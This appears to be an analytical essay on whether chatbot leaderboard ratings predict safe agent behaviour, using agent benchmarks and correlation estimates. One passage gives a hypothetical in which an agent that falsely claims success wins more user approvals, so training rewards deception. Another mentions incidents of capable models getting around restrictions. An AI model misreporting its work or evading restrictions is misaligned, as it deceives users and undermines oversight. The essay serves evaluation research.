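In 2024, Arena ratings could have correlated well with a set of safety benchmarks because both reflected capability, which would not have shown that voters were good judges of safety. Many of the benchmarks from that period also tested whether a model could give the right answer, and more capable models do this better. Later agent tests examine what a model does when the right action is inconvenient. On ODCV-Bench, a very capable model did worst, but Petrova and Burden's general factor shows that such behaviour can still follow a consistent pattern across situations.

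### The case for some transfer, and the case for reversal

The best argument that leaderboard rank predicts safer agent behaviour is that many agent failures are mistakes. A model that misunderstands "clear the old logs" may delete the wrong files, and a better model will misunderstand less often. Voters reward models that follow detailed instructions, and the same skill helps an agent respect a limit such as "don't touch the production database". Developers with the money and staff to top a leaderboard can also afford more safety training. Arena reports improvement across model generations, which fits all of these explanations because text ratings have risen over the same period.

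But this kind of transfer may be of little use for choosing between current models. Suppose text ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.5 with good behaviour as an agent. If votes contain no other information about behaviour, the correlation between ratings and behaviour is 0.35, and it disappears among models of equal capability. With the 27 models on the first Alignment Index, an observed correlation of 0.35 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.64, so it would be hard to distinguish from no correlation.

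A less safe agent could also plausibly be more popular. For example, two agents might each fail at 10 tasks out of 100. One admits every failure and gets 90 approvals. The other always claims success, and users catch only four of the ten false claims, so it gets 96. A developer that trained on those approvals would reward deception. Agent Arena's main rankings have the same weakness to the extent that they rely on users' clicks and praise, which is a good reason for Arena to measure alignment separately.

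Greater capability can also make a misaligned agent more dangerous, because a stronger agent may find ways around a restriction that a weaker one would miss. The incidents with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this pattern, although GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a later model isn't necessarily worse.

There is little evidence that models with higher leaderboard ratings generally behave less safely as agents. The evidence is mostly single incidents, a few striking pairs of models, and an incentive that may or may not affect training. It seems more likely that higher ratings weakly predict safer behaviour across old and new models, but predict it little or not at all among leading models released in the same few months. Arena could test this well because it has both text ratings and alignment scores. An informative test would compare models of similar age and capability, using failure rates for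 each signal instead of a single combined rank.
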